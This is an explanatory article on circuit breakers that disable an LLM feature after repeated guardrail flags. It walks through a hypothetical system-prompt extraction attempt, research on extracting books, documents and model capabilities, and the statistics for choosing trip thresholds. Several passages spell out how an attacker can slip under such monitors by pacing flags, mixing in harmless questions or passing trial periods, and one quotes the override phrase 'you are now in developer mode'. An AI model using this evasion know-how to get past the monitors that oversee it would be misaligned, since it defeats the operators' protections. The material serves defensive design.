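# Circuit breakers that switch off an LLM feature after repeated guardrail triggers

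## How the circuit breaker works and where the idea comes from

A circuit breaker for a large language model (LLM) feature counts how often a safety filter fires and automatically turns the feature off when the count reaches a set limit, for one user, one customer organisation or everybody. It is meant to stop people who try repeatedly to extract the model's hidden instructions, private data, knowledge that its maker withholds, or enough answers to train a copy. A filter that checks each request separately blocks the attempts it recognises, but the attacker can keep trying.

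Suppose a company sells a support assistant to online shops. (The company and all its numbers are hypothetical.) Each shop that buys the assistant is a tenant, one of many customer organisations sharing the service. The shoppers who type into the chat window are the end users. A bicycle shop with 4,000 shoppers in its chat every month is one tenant with 4,000 end users. Microsoft's *Architect multitenant solutions on Azure* likewise treats many users from one organisation or group as a single tenant.

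Before every conversation, the vendor inserts a system prompt, a block of text that the shopper does not see. It sets the assistant's tone, lists the cases to hand over to a person and may include a rule that refunds under $40 need no receipt. OWASP, an open-source community that publishes lists of security risks, advises vendors in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat this text as a secret and to keep passwords and access rules elsewhere. Vendors still have reasons to guard it. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt reveals the daily transaction limit, which helps an attacker get around that limit. ReversingLabs reports that the 2026 edition of the list keeps the risk under a broader name, "hidden context exposure".

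The vendor adds a guardrail, which is a filter or classifier that checks a language model's input or output and can block it. Guardrails work while the product is running and don't require retraining the model, which is part of their definition in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025). In *LLM guardrails*, Sobolik and George have fixed rules and machine-learning classifiers check the prompt, and similar tools check the answer before the user gets it. An output check can also stop an answer midway, according to *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), which lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers with such filters. The support assistant's guardrail looks for requests to reveal the system prompt and for answers that contain passages from it. Each time it fires on a request counts as one flag.

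### From the first flag to the return of service

The vendor has set the breaker to trip when one user collects five flags within ten minutes.

At 14:00 a user of the bicycle shop's chat asks when a parcel will arrive. The guardrail finds nothing wrong, the model answers, and the count stays at zero. At 14:01 the same user asks the assistant to repeat everything above the first message. The guardrail blocks the request, the user gets a polite refusal, and the breaker records one flag against the account. The user then asks for a French translation of "the text above", claims to be an engineer running a test, and asks for the assistant's rules as a poem, which brings the count to four. At 14:07 the user asks for only the first ten words of the instructions. The guardrail blocks that request too, and the fifth flag trips the breaker.

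The breaker is now open, so the user's next question, a genuine one about tyre sizes, doesn't reach the model. The chat window instead shows a fixed message with the shop's email address. The breaker stays open for a set time, called the cooldown, which is thirty minutes here. At 14:37 the breaker becomes half-open and lets three requests through as a trial. If none of them triggers the guardrail, the breaker closes and the count restarts from zero. If any of them does, the user waits another thirty minutes.

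Suppose the guardrail catches nine attempts in ten, every attempt it misses succeeds, and the odds are the same each time. A user who can keep trying will average five successes in fifty attempts, with a 99.5% chance of at least one. If the breaker switches the feature off at the fifth flag, the expected number of successes falls to about 0.56, and the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The breaker therefore helps a lot against an attacker who needs many successes, such as someone collecting training data for a copy of the model, but much less when one success is enough to reveal a short secret. Assuming constant odds also understates the attacker's chances, because people learn from refusals.

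The vendor made four design choices. The signal is what the breaker counts, here flags for attempts to read the system prompt. The trip condition is the rule for switching off, here five flags within ten minutes. The action is what happens when the breaker trips, here a fixed message and a thirty-minute cooldown. The scope is how much of the service stops. The vendor chose to cut off one user, so the bicycle shop's other shoppers noticed nothing, but the same switch could cut off a session, a tenant, the whole feature or the whole service.

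### The pattern from *Release It!*

The design comes from ordinary server software. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, described it in *Release It!*, a book on keeping large systems running. Toolshed Technologies (2007) recommended the book when it was new, and a revised version, *Release It!, 2nd Edition* (2018), followed. Nygard took the name from house wiring. His chapter, listed on O'Reilly's site as *Pattern5.2 Circuit Breaker*, opens with the early days of domestic electricity, when people plugged too many appliances into one circuit and the wires in the walls could get hot enough to burn the house down.

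Nygard was concerned with programs that depend on other programs across a network. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* gives the example of an order service that has to call a payment service. If the payment service hangs, each waiting order ties up a thread, one of the limited number of workers a server has for handling requests. Once all the threads are waiting, the order service is down too, and the failure can spread to whatever depends on it. Programmers often make this worse by retrying the call after every failure. Nygard (2012) objected in *Failure Comes in Flavors* that such faults tend to last for minutes or even hours. An immediate retry therefore nearly always fails too, and it adds load to the other service at the worst moment.

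His remedy is to wrap the risky call in code that has three states. The states' names follow the electrical metaphor, which confuses many newcomers. A closed circuit carries current, so "closed" means the service is running.

| State | Nygard's pattern | The support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Calls go to the remote service; the breaker counts failures | Requests go to the model; the breaker counts flags |
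| Open | Calls fail at once, without reaching the remote service | The user gets a fixed message; the model does not run |
| Half-open | A trial call tests whether the remote service works again | A few trial requests test whether new flags appear |

Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, implemented the idea in a few dozen lines of code in *Circuit Breaker* (2014). His breaker counts timeouts, resets the count to zero whenever a call succeeds, and opens when the count reaches five. After a short wait it allows one trial call, then closes if the call succeeds or waits again if it fails. For real systems, Fowler suggested refinements such as tripping at a failure rate of 50%, or allowing ten timeouts but only three connection failures. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, the counter instead clears at regular intervals so that occasional failures do not add up, and the breaker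 closes only after a set number of successes in a row. Fowler and Microsoft both want staff to be able to trip or reset the breaker by hand.

The breaker mainly helps the caller. The order service gets an immediate signal that payments are unavailable and can queue the order for later, while the payment service receives less traffic. Nygard described the breaker as cutting off "malfunctioning features".

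### An attacker reacts and a fault does not

The support assistant is working properly, and each flag records a request that the guardrail handled correctly. The danger comes from the caller, so this breaker protects in the opposite direction from Nygard's, shielding what the assistant holds from the person calling it. The flags matter mainly as evidence of what the caller will do next, since someone who has tried five times will probably try a sixth, perhaps in wording that the filter misses.

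The more serious change is that a breaker on an LLM feature may face an attacker who can study the refusals, guess the rule and change tactics. The original pattern assumes a fault that does not react to the breaker. A hung database, for example, behaves the same however many failures the breaker has counted. It recovers when someone restarts a component or repairs a connection, as Microsoft notes, so the breaker only has to wait and then check.

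Fowler's counter resets to zero after one success. This is sensible for timeouts, because a payment service that has just answered is probably working again. If the counter tracked flags instead, a user could make four attempts on the system prompt, ask one question about delivery, and repeat this indefinitely without tripping the breaker. A breaker that trips at a 50% failure rate is no harder to get around, because asking two harmless questions for every attempt keeps the rate at a third. Harmless questions don't lower the count in Microsoft's version, which clears at intervals, but a patient user can stop short of the limit and wait for the next interval. In each case the attacker deliberately controls both the successes and the failures. Standard circuit breaker libraries assume that nobody does this, and an engineer who feeds them flags instead of timeouts keeps that assumption.

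The breaker's responses also help attackers. OWASP expects people to work out many of a system's guardrails by sending messages and looking at the results, and a trip is one more result. Microsoft suggests that a service which refuses a request can include the expected delay, which helps well-behaved programs but also reveals the length of the cooldown to an attacker. An attacker can also exploit the half-open trial, because three harmless questions are enough to pass it.

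Nygard's slides list malicious users and screen-scrapers (programs that copy a website's pages in bulk) among the causes of instability. He treated them as a source of excess load to divert or slow down, and reserved the circuit breaker for remote systems that fail or respond too slowly.

### Rate limits, kill switches and other circuit breakers

A rate limiter counts all requests, harmless or not, and refuses those above a set pace. The user in the example sent six messages in seven minutes, which no ordinary rate limit would stop, though five of them were attempts to read the system prompt. A shop could hit its rate limit during a holiday sale without triggering a guardrail. A user can recover from a rate limit by slowing down, but an open breaker stays open through the cooldown regardless of the user's pace.

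Writers on LLM security have merged the two ideas, often using "circuit breaker" to mean a cap on consumption. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) groups circuit breakers with token budgets (tokens are the word fragments that models process), quotas and timeouts, as defences against floods of resource-intensive requests. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the "unbounded consumption" entry in the new list that OWASP (2026) released in September called for "agent-level circuit breakers". The reasoning was that one well-crafted input that takes little effort to send can now trigger a very resource-intensive computation, so counting requests is no longer enough.

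An open-source package, laravelsecurityaudit's *laravel-ai-circuit-breaker*, includes a breaker of this type. It adds up estimated input tokens and calls over a rolling window and opens, with a cooldown, when a tenant's use spikes. It is close to the support assistant's breaker except for the signal it uses. That difference matters because somebody who extracts the system prompt in half a dozen short messages uses very few tokens and would not trigger it.

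A person decides when to use a kill switch. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes switches that operators keep for years so that they can turn off non-essential parts of a website, such as a recommendations panel, under heavy load. (The flags in his title are configuration settings, not guardrail flags.) He calls such a switch "a manually-managed Circuit Breaker", and Flagsmith's *What Is a Kill Switch in Software* treats the two terms as near synonyms. A person can consider facts that a counter cannot, such as that the bicycle shop has hired someone to test its security this week. But the attack in the example took six minutes from the first flag to the fifth, so an operator would have had to be watching that account at the time to stop it.

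Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used the name "circuit breakers" for a training method that alters a model's internal representations, the numerical patterns it computes as it writes, so that harmful output breaks off partway. This method does not count flags or switch off a feature. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argued that its robustness may have been overestimated.

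Software can also apply Nygard's original pattern to the guardrail itself, with the opposite effect to the support assistant's breaker. In cdot65's *Circuit breaker*, the breaker responds to failures of an outside service that scans requests for threats. After the scanner fails five times in a row (the default), the software stops calling it for sixty seconds and marks every request as allowed, so the model runs without its guardrail while the breaker is open.

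## Which extraction attacks set off a guardrail repeatedly

The guardrail in the bicycle shop's chat missed one attempt in ten. A vendor can install a much better one and still lose to an attacker who keeps trying. Let p be the chance that a single attempt slips through. The chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. Take p = 0.5%, an assumed figure for a guardrail that stops 199 attempts in 200. The attacker's chance of at least one success is 2.5% after 5 attempts, 39% after 100 and 99.3% after 1,000.

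On average, the first success comes at attempt 200, after 199 flags. A guardrail that evaluates each request separately doesn't use those flags. A breaker that trips at the fifth flag limits the attacker's chance of success to about 2.5%, at least until the cooldown ends or the attacker opens another account.

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals, so p tends to rise as they go, and attack programs adapt in the same way automatically. Occasionally the dependence helps the defender. A filter that always gives the same result for the same text will block every copy of a message it has blocked once, so the attacker has to keep writing variations. The formula is therefore useful for showing the scale of the problem, but it doesn't reliably predict when a particular attacker will get through.

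Whether the attacker needs one success or many also determines how useful a late trip is. If the breaker trips a minute after the model has printed its system prompt, the prompt has already leaked, and the vendor can only rewrite it. An attacker who is training a copy of the model gains more with every answer, so a late trip still limits the loss. For example, if a campaign aims for 100,000 answers and the breaker trips after 2,000 (both numbers are assumed), the attacker is denied 98% of the planned answers.

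Whether a guardrail fires depends on when it runs and how much text it examines. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by whether they check the prompt before the model runs, the model's internal features while it runs, or the answer afterwards. It also sorts them by whether they examine individual tokens, a whole prompt or answer, or the conversation so far. A refusal by the model itself doesn't trigger a guardrail, so the breaker doesn't count it unless the vendor includes refusals too.

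### The system prompt

Attempts to extract a system prompt are often short. An attacker may ask for the hidden instructions outright, ask the model to complete a template, or ask about its "guidelines" and then about their exact wording, which a confused customer might also do. Input and output filters can both catch these attempts, as in the support assistant.

The number of flags depends heavily on the attacker's method. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested two public input filters, PromptGuard 2 and LLM Guard, on four families of attack mixed with nine times as much harmless traffic. Both filters caught more than 90% of the attempts in two of the families. They caught about 57% and 78% of the attempts by PLeak, which searches automatically for effective wording. Against LeakAgent, an attack program trained by trial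 and error, PromptGuard 2 caught 35% and LLM Guard about 71%.

If the odds of catching each attempt are again assumed constant, a breaker that trips at five flags will trip at about the fifth attempt when the filter catches 95% of attempts. When the filter catches 35%, the breaker trips on average at about the fourteenth attempt, after about nine have reached the model. The most capable attackers therefore get the most attempts past the filter before the breaker trips.

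Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, which links each message to the most similar earlier one in the same session. A classifier then examines any unusually large cluster of linked messages. If the cluster looks like extraction, AdvGuard refuses everything else in that session. It is therefore a circuit breaker for a single session, triggered by the pattern of messages instead of a count of flags. In tests on conversational data, its single-message detector alone caught 69% of the attack messages. With the links added, it caught all of them, and false alarms on harmless messages stayed below 3.5%.

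AdvGuard is weakest at the start of an attack, because the researchers set it to analyse a cluster only once the cluster holds 30 messages. Until then it depends on the single-message detector. That detector caught at least 95% of the openly suspicious requests in several collections, but a direct attack can succeed in one turn. When the researchers let PLeak and LeakAgent adapt to the replies, the two programs recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The target models were small and open, among them GPT-2 from 2019, so the figures without a defence are weak evidence of how vulnerable today's commercial products are.

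A system prompt can also leak in pieces. An attacker may learn the refund rule from one answer and the list of banned topics from another. If the breaker trips between the two answers, the attacker gets the refund rule but not the list. This makes a long prompt with many separate rules somewhat easier to protect than a short one with a single valuable line.

### Memorised training data

Language models can reproduce some of the texts they learned from, including whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to carry on verbatim. If the model refused, an automated procedure kept trying, up to 10,000 times. Once the model started copying, they repeatedly asked it to continue.

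These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Repeated attempts to get past the refusal | Requests to continue | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | 70.3% |

Each row describes one run, and the settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. All four models are also old by now, but the order of events is still relevant to a breaker. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a long series of failures came first, followed by several hundred requests that met almost no resistance. If the vendor counts refusals, a breaker set at five would have stopped this run within its first few attempts, long before attempt 258. A breaker that misses that phase may not trip later, because the researchers often sent hundreds of requests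 to continue without meeting a guardrail. The expense would not have stopped them either, since the continuation phase cost about $120 for the nearly complete copy from Claude and $2.44 for three-quarters of the book from Gemini.

Gemini and Grok did not refuse the opening request, so a breaker that counted such refusals would have stayed at zero. A filter that compares answers with known texts could still have fired. Google has such a filter for copyrighted material, and in early runs it made Gemini stop returning text after a number of turns. In some later runs it produced only occasional empty responses. A guardrail that checks the whole session could also have flagged the 171 consecutive requests to continue the same novel, because few readers would make that many.

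A vendor can't predict the number of refusals from a published refusal rate. *RECAP* (2025) also asked models for verbatim passages from copyrighted books, and found that Claude 3.7 refused 96.2% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.2%, GPT-4.1 2.9% and DeepSeek-V3 1.6%. Gemini and GPT-4.1 switched places in the test by Ahmed and colleagues, where Gemini complied at once and GPT-4.1 complied only after thousands of attempts. The two projects worded their requests differently, and the wording seems to matter at least as much as the model.

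The loss is mostly cumulative, because an attacker who extracts one chapter of a book still lacks the rest. But if a model has memorised someone's phone number, a single answer is enough to reveal it.

### Documents behind a search function

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of the company's own documents for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The bicycle shop might load its repair manuals into the store and, by mistake, its supplier contracts. An attacker who asks enough different questions can copy the store piece by piece.

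*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on four collections, including medical consultations and the emails of the energy company Enron. In five of the attacks, one part of every message steers the search towards a new region of the collection, and the other orders the model to repeat whatever the search has found. This order reveals the attack. When the researchers had a language model judge the intent of each incoming message, it blocked most of these messages, so a breaker that trips after five flags would switch the feature off almost immediately.

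The sixth attack, called IKEA, asks natural-sounding questions about subjects in the store and never asks for a copy. The intent filter was ineffective against it, so a breaker fed by that filter would probably never trip. However, the attacker gets little of the original wording, because the model answers in its own words. On two collections of medical questions, one in Chinese and one in Vietnamese, the answers' word-for-word overlap with the retrieved documents scored 0.2 and 2 out of 100. Two of the attacks that demand copying scored between 53 and 100. The low overlap is a real protection for a publisher whose product is the text itself, but it does little for the bicycle shop, since a paraphrase is enough to give a competitor the wholesale price of a tyre.

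Another common defence discards passages that are only weakly related to the question. Qi and colleagues measured what share of the retrieved passages were new to the attacker. Without any defence, the best of the attacks that demand copying reached 61% and IKEA reached 25%. With the relevance rule in place, the copying attack fell to 24% while IKEA rose to 31%, the highest share of the six attacks. IKEA's questions resemble those of real users, so the passages they retrieve are relevant enough to pass the rule. A vendor who combines an intent filter, a relevance rule and a flag-counting breaker is well protected against the crude attacks, but the most effective remaining attack is IKEA, which raises the fewest flags.

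Copying a document store takes many messages. Qi and colleagues compared the attacks' costs over 200 queries each, and *SNAPRAG* (2026) tracked attacks over their first 1,000 to 2,000 queries to measure how many they needed to obtain a given percentage of the store. The documents leak gradually, so stopping an attack at query 50 protects most of them. That may not be enough for a medical chatbot, because the attacker could be looking for one patient's record.

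### Knowledge that the maker withholds

Developers of the largest models try to stop them from giving detailed help with topics such as biological weapons. Attackers' requests for this help range from plain questions to heavily disguised ones. Classifiers built to detect such requests check the questions and, in some products, the answers too. A failed attempt therefore usually raises a flag, and a successful attack tends to raise many.

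*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that an automated search against leading safeguards, run on accounts exempt from bans, took hundreds of thousands of queries and drew many flags. The paper therefore recommends monitoring across batches of requests.

People working by hand also need many attempts. Davies and colleagues describe a public contest in which participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's classifiers, in more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four participants obtained harmful answers to the eight target questions. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards for any question.

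There was one successful participant for every 75,000 chats, but that rate is the wrong value for p in the formula. The few who succeeded were skilled and improved their approach as they went, while most of the others might have failed however long they continued. A vendor who sets the breaker by the average user's odds will underestimate the few users the breaker needs to stop.

Searching for a universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort and sets off the guardrail repeatedly, but the attacker needs to succeed only once. The attacker can then ask question after question without setting off the guardrail, and each answer adds to the harm. A breaker that counts flags works only during the search. Once the search succeeds, the flags stop and the count falls to zero as the window moves on, which looks the same on the vendor's dashboard as an attacker giving up.

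### The model's capabilities

Distillation differs from the other four attacks because its requests break no content rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that closely resembles those the company had seen in such campaigns. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers could have written it, so Anthropic regards it as a sign of distillation only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

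Such a prompt contains nothing that would trigger a filter for dangerous content, personal data or attempts on the system prompt. The flag count can stay at zero throughout, even in campaigns as large as those Anthropic disclosed, which totaled more than 16 million exchanges. In that case, lowering the limit from five flags to two would make no difference.

Researchers' test attacks look equally ordinary. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws its queries from school mathematics problems, trivia, science questions and real conversations with chatbots. Its standard attack sends 1,000 queries, and it also tests budgets of 100 and 10,000.

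To catch this, the breaker needs a detector that judges many requests together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built one that never decides whether a single query is suspicious. It converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that queries about similar things get similar numbers. It then takes a batch of 1,500 incoming queries, compares it with equally large batches of past normal traffic, and calculates

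difference = (average similarity within the incoming batch) + (average similarity within the normal batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches)

The result is close to zero when both batches come from the same mixture of users, because a query then resembles those in the other batch about as much as those in its own. It rises when the incoming batch contains a large block of queries on one narrow subject. To set the alarm threshold, the detector compares normal batches with each other many times and picks the level that 95% of those comparisons stay below. The vendor doesn't need examples of attacks, which few vendors have.

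In the tests, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. It also caught every batch in which a quarter of the queries were attacks, but it caught only 93.7% of batches when the share was a tenth and 59% when it was a twentieth (75 of 1,500 queries). The normal queries came from research datasets, several of them built around a single task such as sorting film reviews. Traffic on a live service changes with the season and with every new customer, so a vendor should expect a false alarm rate above 0.3% until it has tested the detector on its own users.

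The support assistant's breaker trips after five flags, each tied to one message from one user. A single alarm from this detector covers 1,500 messages, so a vendor connecting it to a breaker would probably set the breaker to trip on the first or second alarm. If the batch came from one account, the vendor knows whom to cut off, but an alarm on a batch that mixes many customers' traffic shows only that somebody is probably copying the model and doesn't identify the account.

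Batch size also sets the minimum number of answers an attacker can get before detection. An attacker who sends the benchmark's standard 1,000 queries from one account gets every answer before the first batch of 1,500 is full. Smaller batches would allow earlier detection, but chance differences between them would be larger, making a weak attack harder to tell from noise. In a campaign of millions of exchanges, 1,500 answers are a negligible share, so the delay does the vendor little harm.

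## Deciding when to trip

A guardrail or a batch detector produces one signal at a time, and the vendor has to decide how many signals justify switching the feature off. The support assistant's rule, five flags within ten minutes, is about the simplest possible. Its general form is k flags within a window of length w, and a program can apply it by keeping a list of times for each user:

```
when the guardrail flags a request from user u:
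    add the current time to u's list
    delete every time in u's list that is older than w
    if u's list holds k times or more:
        open the breaker for u
```

The program runs only when the guardrail flags a request, and it doesn't need to store what anyone wrote. It uses a sliding window, so at each flag it looks back over the previous ten minutes. Microsoft's counter stores only one number per user, but it can miss a burst of flags that spans a reset. If the counter clears at 14:10, a user can collect four flags at 14:09 and four more at 14:11 without tripping the breaker.

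A sliding window closes that gap, but a patient attacker can still trigger four flags every ten minutes, or 576 a day, without tripping the breaker. A limit of five flags in 24 hours reduces that to four a day. The longer window also gives mistaken flags more time to add up, so the breaker is more likely to switch the feature off for innocent users.

### How often innocent users trip the breaker

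Suppose a user sends 200 requests a day and the guardrail wrongly flags 0.1% of them (both numbers are assumed). That makes 0.2 flags on an average day. If each wrong flag is independent of the others, the number of flags in a day approximately follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly n flags is

e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

where λ is the average, here 0.2. Adding up the probabilities for five flags and more gives 2.3 in a million. A limit of five a day would therefore trip about 2.3 times per million user-days. With a limit of three the figure is about 1,150, and with a limit of one it is 181,000, or nearly one day in five. Each extra flag that the vendor tolerates cuts false trips by a factor of 10 to 25, at the price of one more flagged attempt for every attacker.

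These figures are for a counter that resets at midnight. A sliding 24-hour window trips about 11 times per million user-days, because it also catches clusters of flags that span midnight.

The same limit gives very different results for other users. A toxicologist might also send 200 requests a day, but the guardrail might wrongly flag 5% of them because of their vocabulary. A tenant with many shoppers might send 10,000 requests a day, with the ordinary 0.1% wrongly flagged. Both would average ten wrong flags a day.

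| | Requests per day | Wrongly flagged | Average flags per day | Days with five or more flags | Daily limit for about 2.3 false trips per million days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.00023% | 5 |
| Specialist | 200 | 5% | 10 | 97% | 28 |
| Tenant | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 97% | 28 |

A limit that works for one user therefore doesn't carry over to other users or to a tenant. Raising everybody's limit to 28 would avoid cutting off the specialist, but it would also let an attacker on an ordinary account trigger 27 flags a day without tripping the breaker.

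The assumed 0.1% is in a realistic range. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several versions of Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. On live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. If all those flags were wrong, a limit of five a day for the user with 200 requests a day would trip about 1,100 times per million user-days at the older rate and less than 0.1 times at the newer one. Lowering the flag rate less than eightfold would cut false trips by a factor of about 15,000, because a false trip needs five errors on the same day.

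The gap between ordinary users and specialists can also be wider than in the table. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the older system, reports wrong flags on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and on 26% of those in a harder set. A chemist whose work resembled the harder set would get five flags in about the first twenty questions.

The Poisson model probably underestimates the rate of false trips. When the guardrail blocks a harmless question, people tend to rephrase it, and the guardrail may well block the new version too. If one wrong flag in a thousand led to four more this way, users who send 200 requests a day would cause an extra 200 false trips per million user-days, nearly 90 times the Poisson figure.

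### Shares, decay and weights

Dividing flags by requests solves the problem of the large tenant. At an error rate of 0.1%, innocent traffic produces about one flag per thousand requests, whatever the volume. The vendor could trip the breaker at ten flags in a block of a thousand requests, a share of 1%. This tenant sends ten blocks a day, so it would have about one false trip per million days. The rule also needs a minimum number of requests, since a new user whose first request is wrongly flagged has a share of 100%.

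Tripping the breaker based on the share of requests that trigger guardrails doesn't help the specialist, whose share is 5% on a normal day. It also makes a lone attacker hard to detect in a large tenant, where five attempts among 10,000 requests raise the share by only 0.05 percentage points. How the vendor should count triggers across a tenant's users depends on whom it is prepared to cut off.

Another refinement replaces the window with a score that decays. At each flag, the program calculates

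new score = old score × 2^(−t/h) + 1

where t is the time since the last flag and h is the half-life, the time in which the score halves. With a half-life of ten minutes and a limit of 4, the attack in the bicycle shop's chat still trips the breaker at the fifth flag, with a score of 4.1 if the flags came at even intervals between 14:01 and 14:07. The program has to store only two numbers per user, and an attacker no longer gains anything by waiting for the exact moment at which an old flag drops out of the window. There is still a safe pace, though. One flag every 4.2 minutes keeps the score just under 4, which allows about 340 flags a day. A vendor can run a second score with a half-life of several days alongside the first, so that one reacts to bursts and the other to slow persistence.

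So far every flag has counted the same. A vendor might prefer a request for nerve agent synthesis to count for more than a rude word, and a flag that the classifier raised with 99% confidence to count for more than a borderline one. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, works out a scheme of this kind for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the model and reads every message. The proxy searches each of the user's messages for fixed text patterns. A phrase such as "you are now in developer mode" scores 0.5, and a claim that an administrator has approved the request scores 0.3. The score for the conversation is

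highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 for each category beyond the first

with bonuses when scores keep rising or when the user keeps sending nearly the same text. The proxy blocks the request at 0.7.

Corll started from a flaw in the more obvious rule of averaging message scores. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many there are, so persistence never pushes it over 0.7. Under his formula, four such messages score 0.95. In tests, the formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations, which were synthetic and assembled from known attack phrases, and wrongly blocked 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, or 1.2%. It caught nothing in two other collections, in which attackers use innocuous language throughout. The 1.2% false-positive rate is also high for a circuit breaker, since a harmless user with five conversations a day would trip it about every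 17 days.

With hand-picked weights, a small change can also have a large effect. When Corll raised the factor for persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, the share of attacks caught rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. The weakest categories score 0.3, and 0.3 + 0.4 is exactly the limit of 0.7, so a whole class of attacks reached the limit at once. An attacker who knows the formula can stay under the limit by sticking to phrases worth 0.5, varying the wording and keeping them below 44% of all messages.

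Each type of violation can also have its own counter. The support assistant might trip at five flags for attempts on the system prompt, at twenty for abusive language and at one for a request about nerve agents. This keeps an angry customer from being mistaken for someone trying to extract the system prompt. Corll's formula instead treats variety as a sign that someone is testing several approaches, which has some merit. If five separate counters each trip at five, an attacker can collect four flags on each, twenty in all, without tripping any of them. A vendor with separate counters therefore also needs a limit on the total.

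### Sequential tests

Statistics offers a way to calculate the weights. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War to decide as early as possible between two explanations for a series of results. Here the explanations are that the user is innocent or that the user is an attacker. Suppose the guardrail flags 0.1% of an innocent user's requests and 30% of an attacker's. (Both rates are assumed, but the second is close to the 35% that PromptGuard 2 managed against LeakAgent.) After each request, the test adds to a running score the logarithm of how much more probable the result is for an attacker:

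- for a flag, ln(0.30 / 0.001) = +5.7
- for a pass, ln(0.70 / 0.999) = −0.36

A score of 13.8 means that the user's record is a million times more probable for an attacker than for an innocent user, because ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. An innocent user's chance of ever reaching that score is at most one in a million, so a vendor who accepts that risk sets the upper limit there. Wald's test also has a lower limit, where it declares the user innocent and stops. If the vendor accepts a 1% risk of clearing an attacker, the lower limit is about −4.6, which a user can reach with thirteen passes in a row. Stopping there suits a factory inspecting a batch of parts, because the batch doesn't change afterwards. On a chat service, an attacker could end the test by asking thirteen questions about tyres, then attack the system prompt.

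CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, removes this weakness by restarting. E. S. Page published it in 1954. It uses the same additions and subtractions, but the score never falls below zero and there is no lower limit:

new score = max(0, old score + 5.7 for a flag or − 0.36 for a pass)

Even after a month of good behavior, an attacker's score starts from zero, like everyone else's. Three flags in a row bring it to 17.1, over the limit of 13.8. The score still crosses the limit with up to nine passes between the first flag and the third. With ten, it reaches only about 13.6, and the breaker needs a fourth flag to trip.

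Under the assumed rates, an attacker trips this CUSUM after ten or eleven requests on average, compared with about seventeen for a limit of five flags in a sliding 24-hour window. Both trip falsely about 11 times per million user-days for the innocent user with 200 requests a day. The CUSUM can trip two flags earlier because it requires the flags to be close together. Seventeen unflagged requests cancel out a flag, whereas the daily limit still counts a flag from 199 requests ago. The CUSUM therefore misses an attacker who spaces five attempts across an afternoon, which the daily limit catches.

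A CUSUM runs indefinitely, so an innocent user who sends enough requests will eventually trip it. Since the chance of a false alarm is always 100%, statisticians instead use the average time between false alarms. In theory, a limit of 13.8 guarantees an average of at least a million requests, and with the assumed rates the average is about 18 million. That is about 240 years for one user sending 200 requests a day, but a service with 100,000 such users would see about one false trip a day.

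The spacing also gives an attacker a way around the test. If a fraction p of a user's requests draw flags, the score changes on average by 5.7p − 0.36(1 − p) per request, which is zero when p is about 5.9%. Below that share the score doesn't rise on average, and an attacker who asks seventeen harmless questions after every flag brings it back to zero each time. The vendor can lower the break-even share to about 0.9% by designing the test for a slower attacker, such as one with 3% of requests flagged, but a trip then takes at least five flags.

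The breaker would still trip too often for a specialist. A toxicologist with 5% of requests flagged is just below the break-even share, and chance clusters of flags would trip the breaker roughly once a day. Replacing the 0.1% rate with the toxicologist's own 5% fixes this, because each flag then adds only 1.8 to the score and it takes at least eight flags to trip the breaker. But the vendor has to know that the user is a specialist, and an attacker has reason to claim to be one.

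A CUSUM can also use a classifier's confidence directly, even for messages that aren't flagged. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a risk score r for each turn of a conversation, converts it to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. Suppose a typical harmless turn scores 2% and one turn scores 20%. A guardrail that blocks at 50% wouldn't flag that turn, but the turn would still add 2.5 to the CUSUM.

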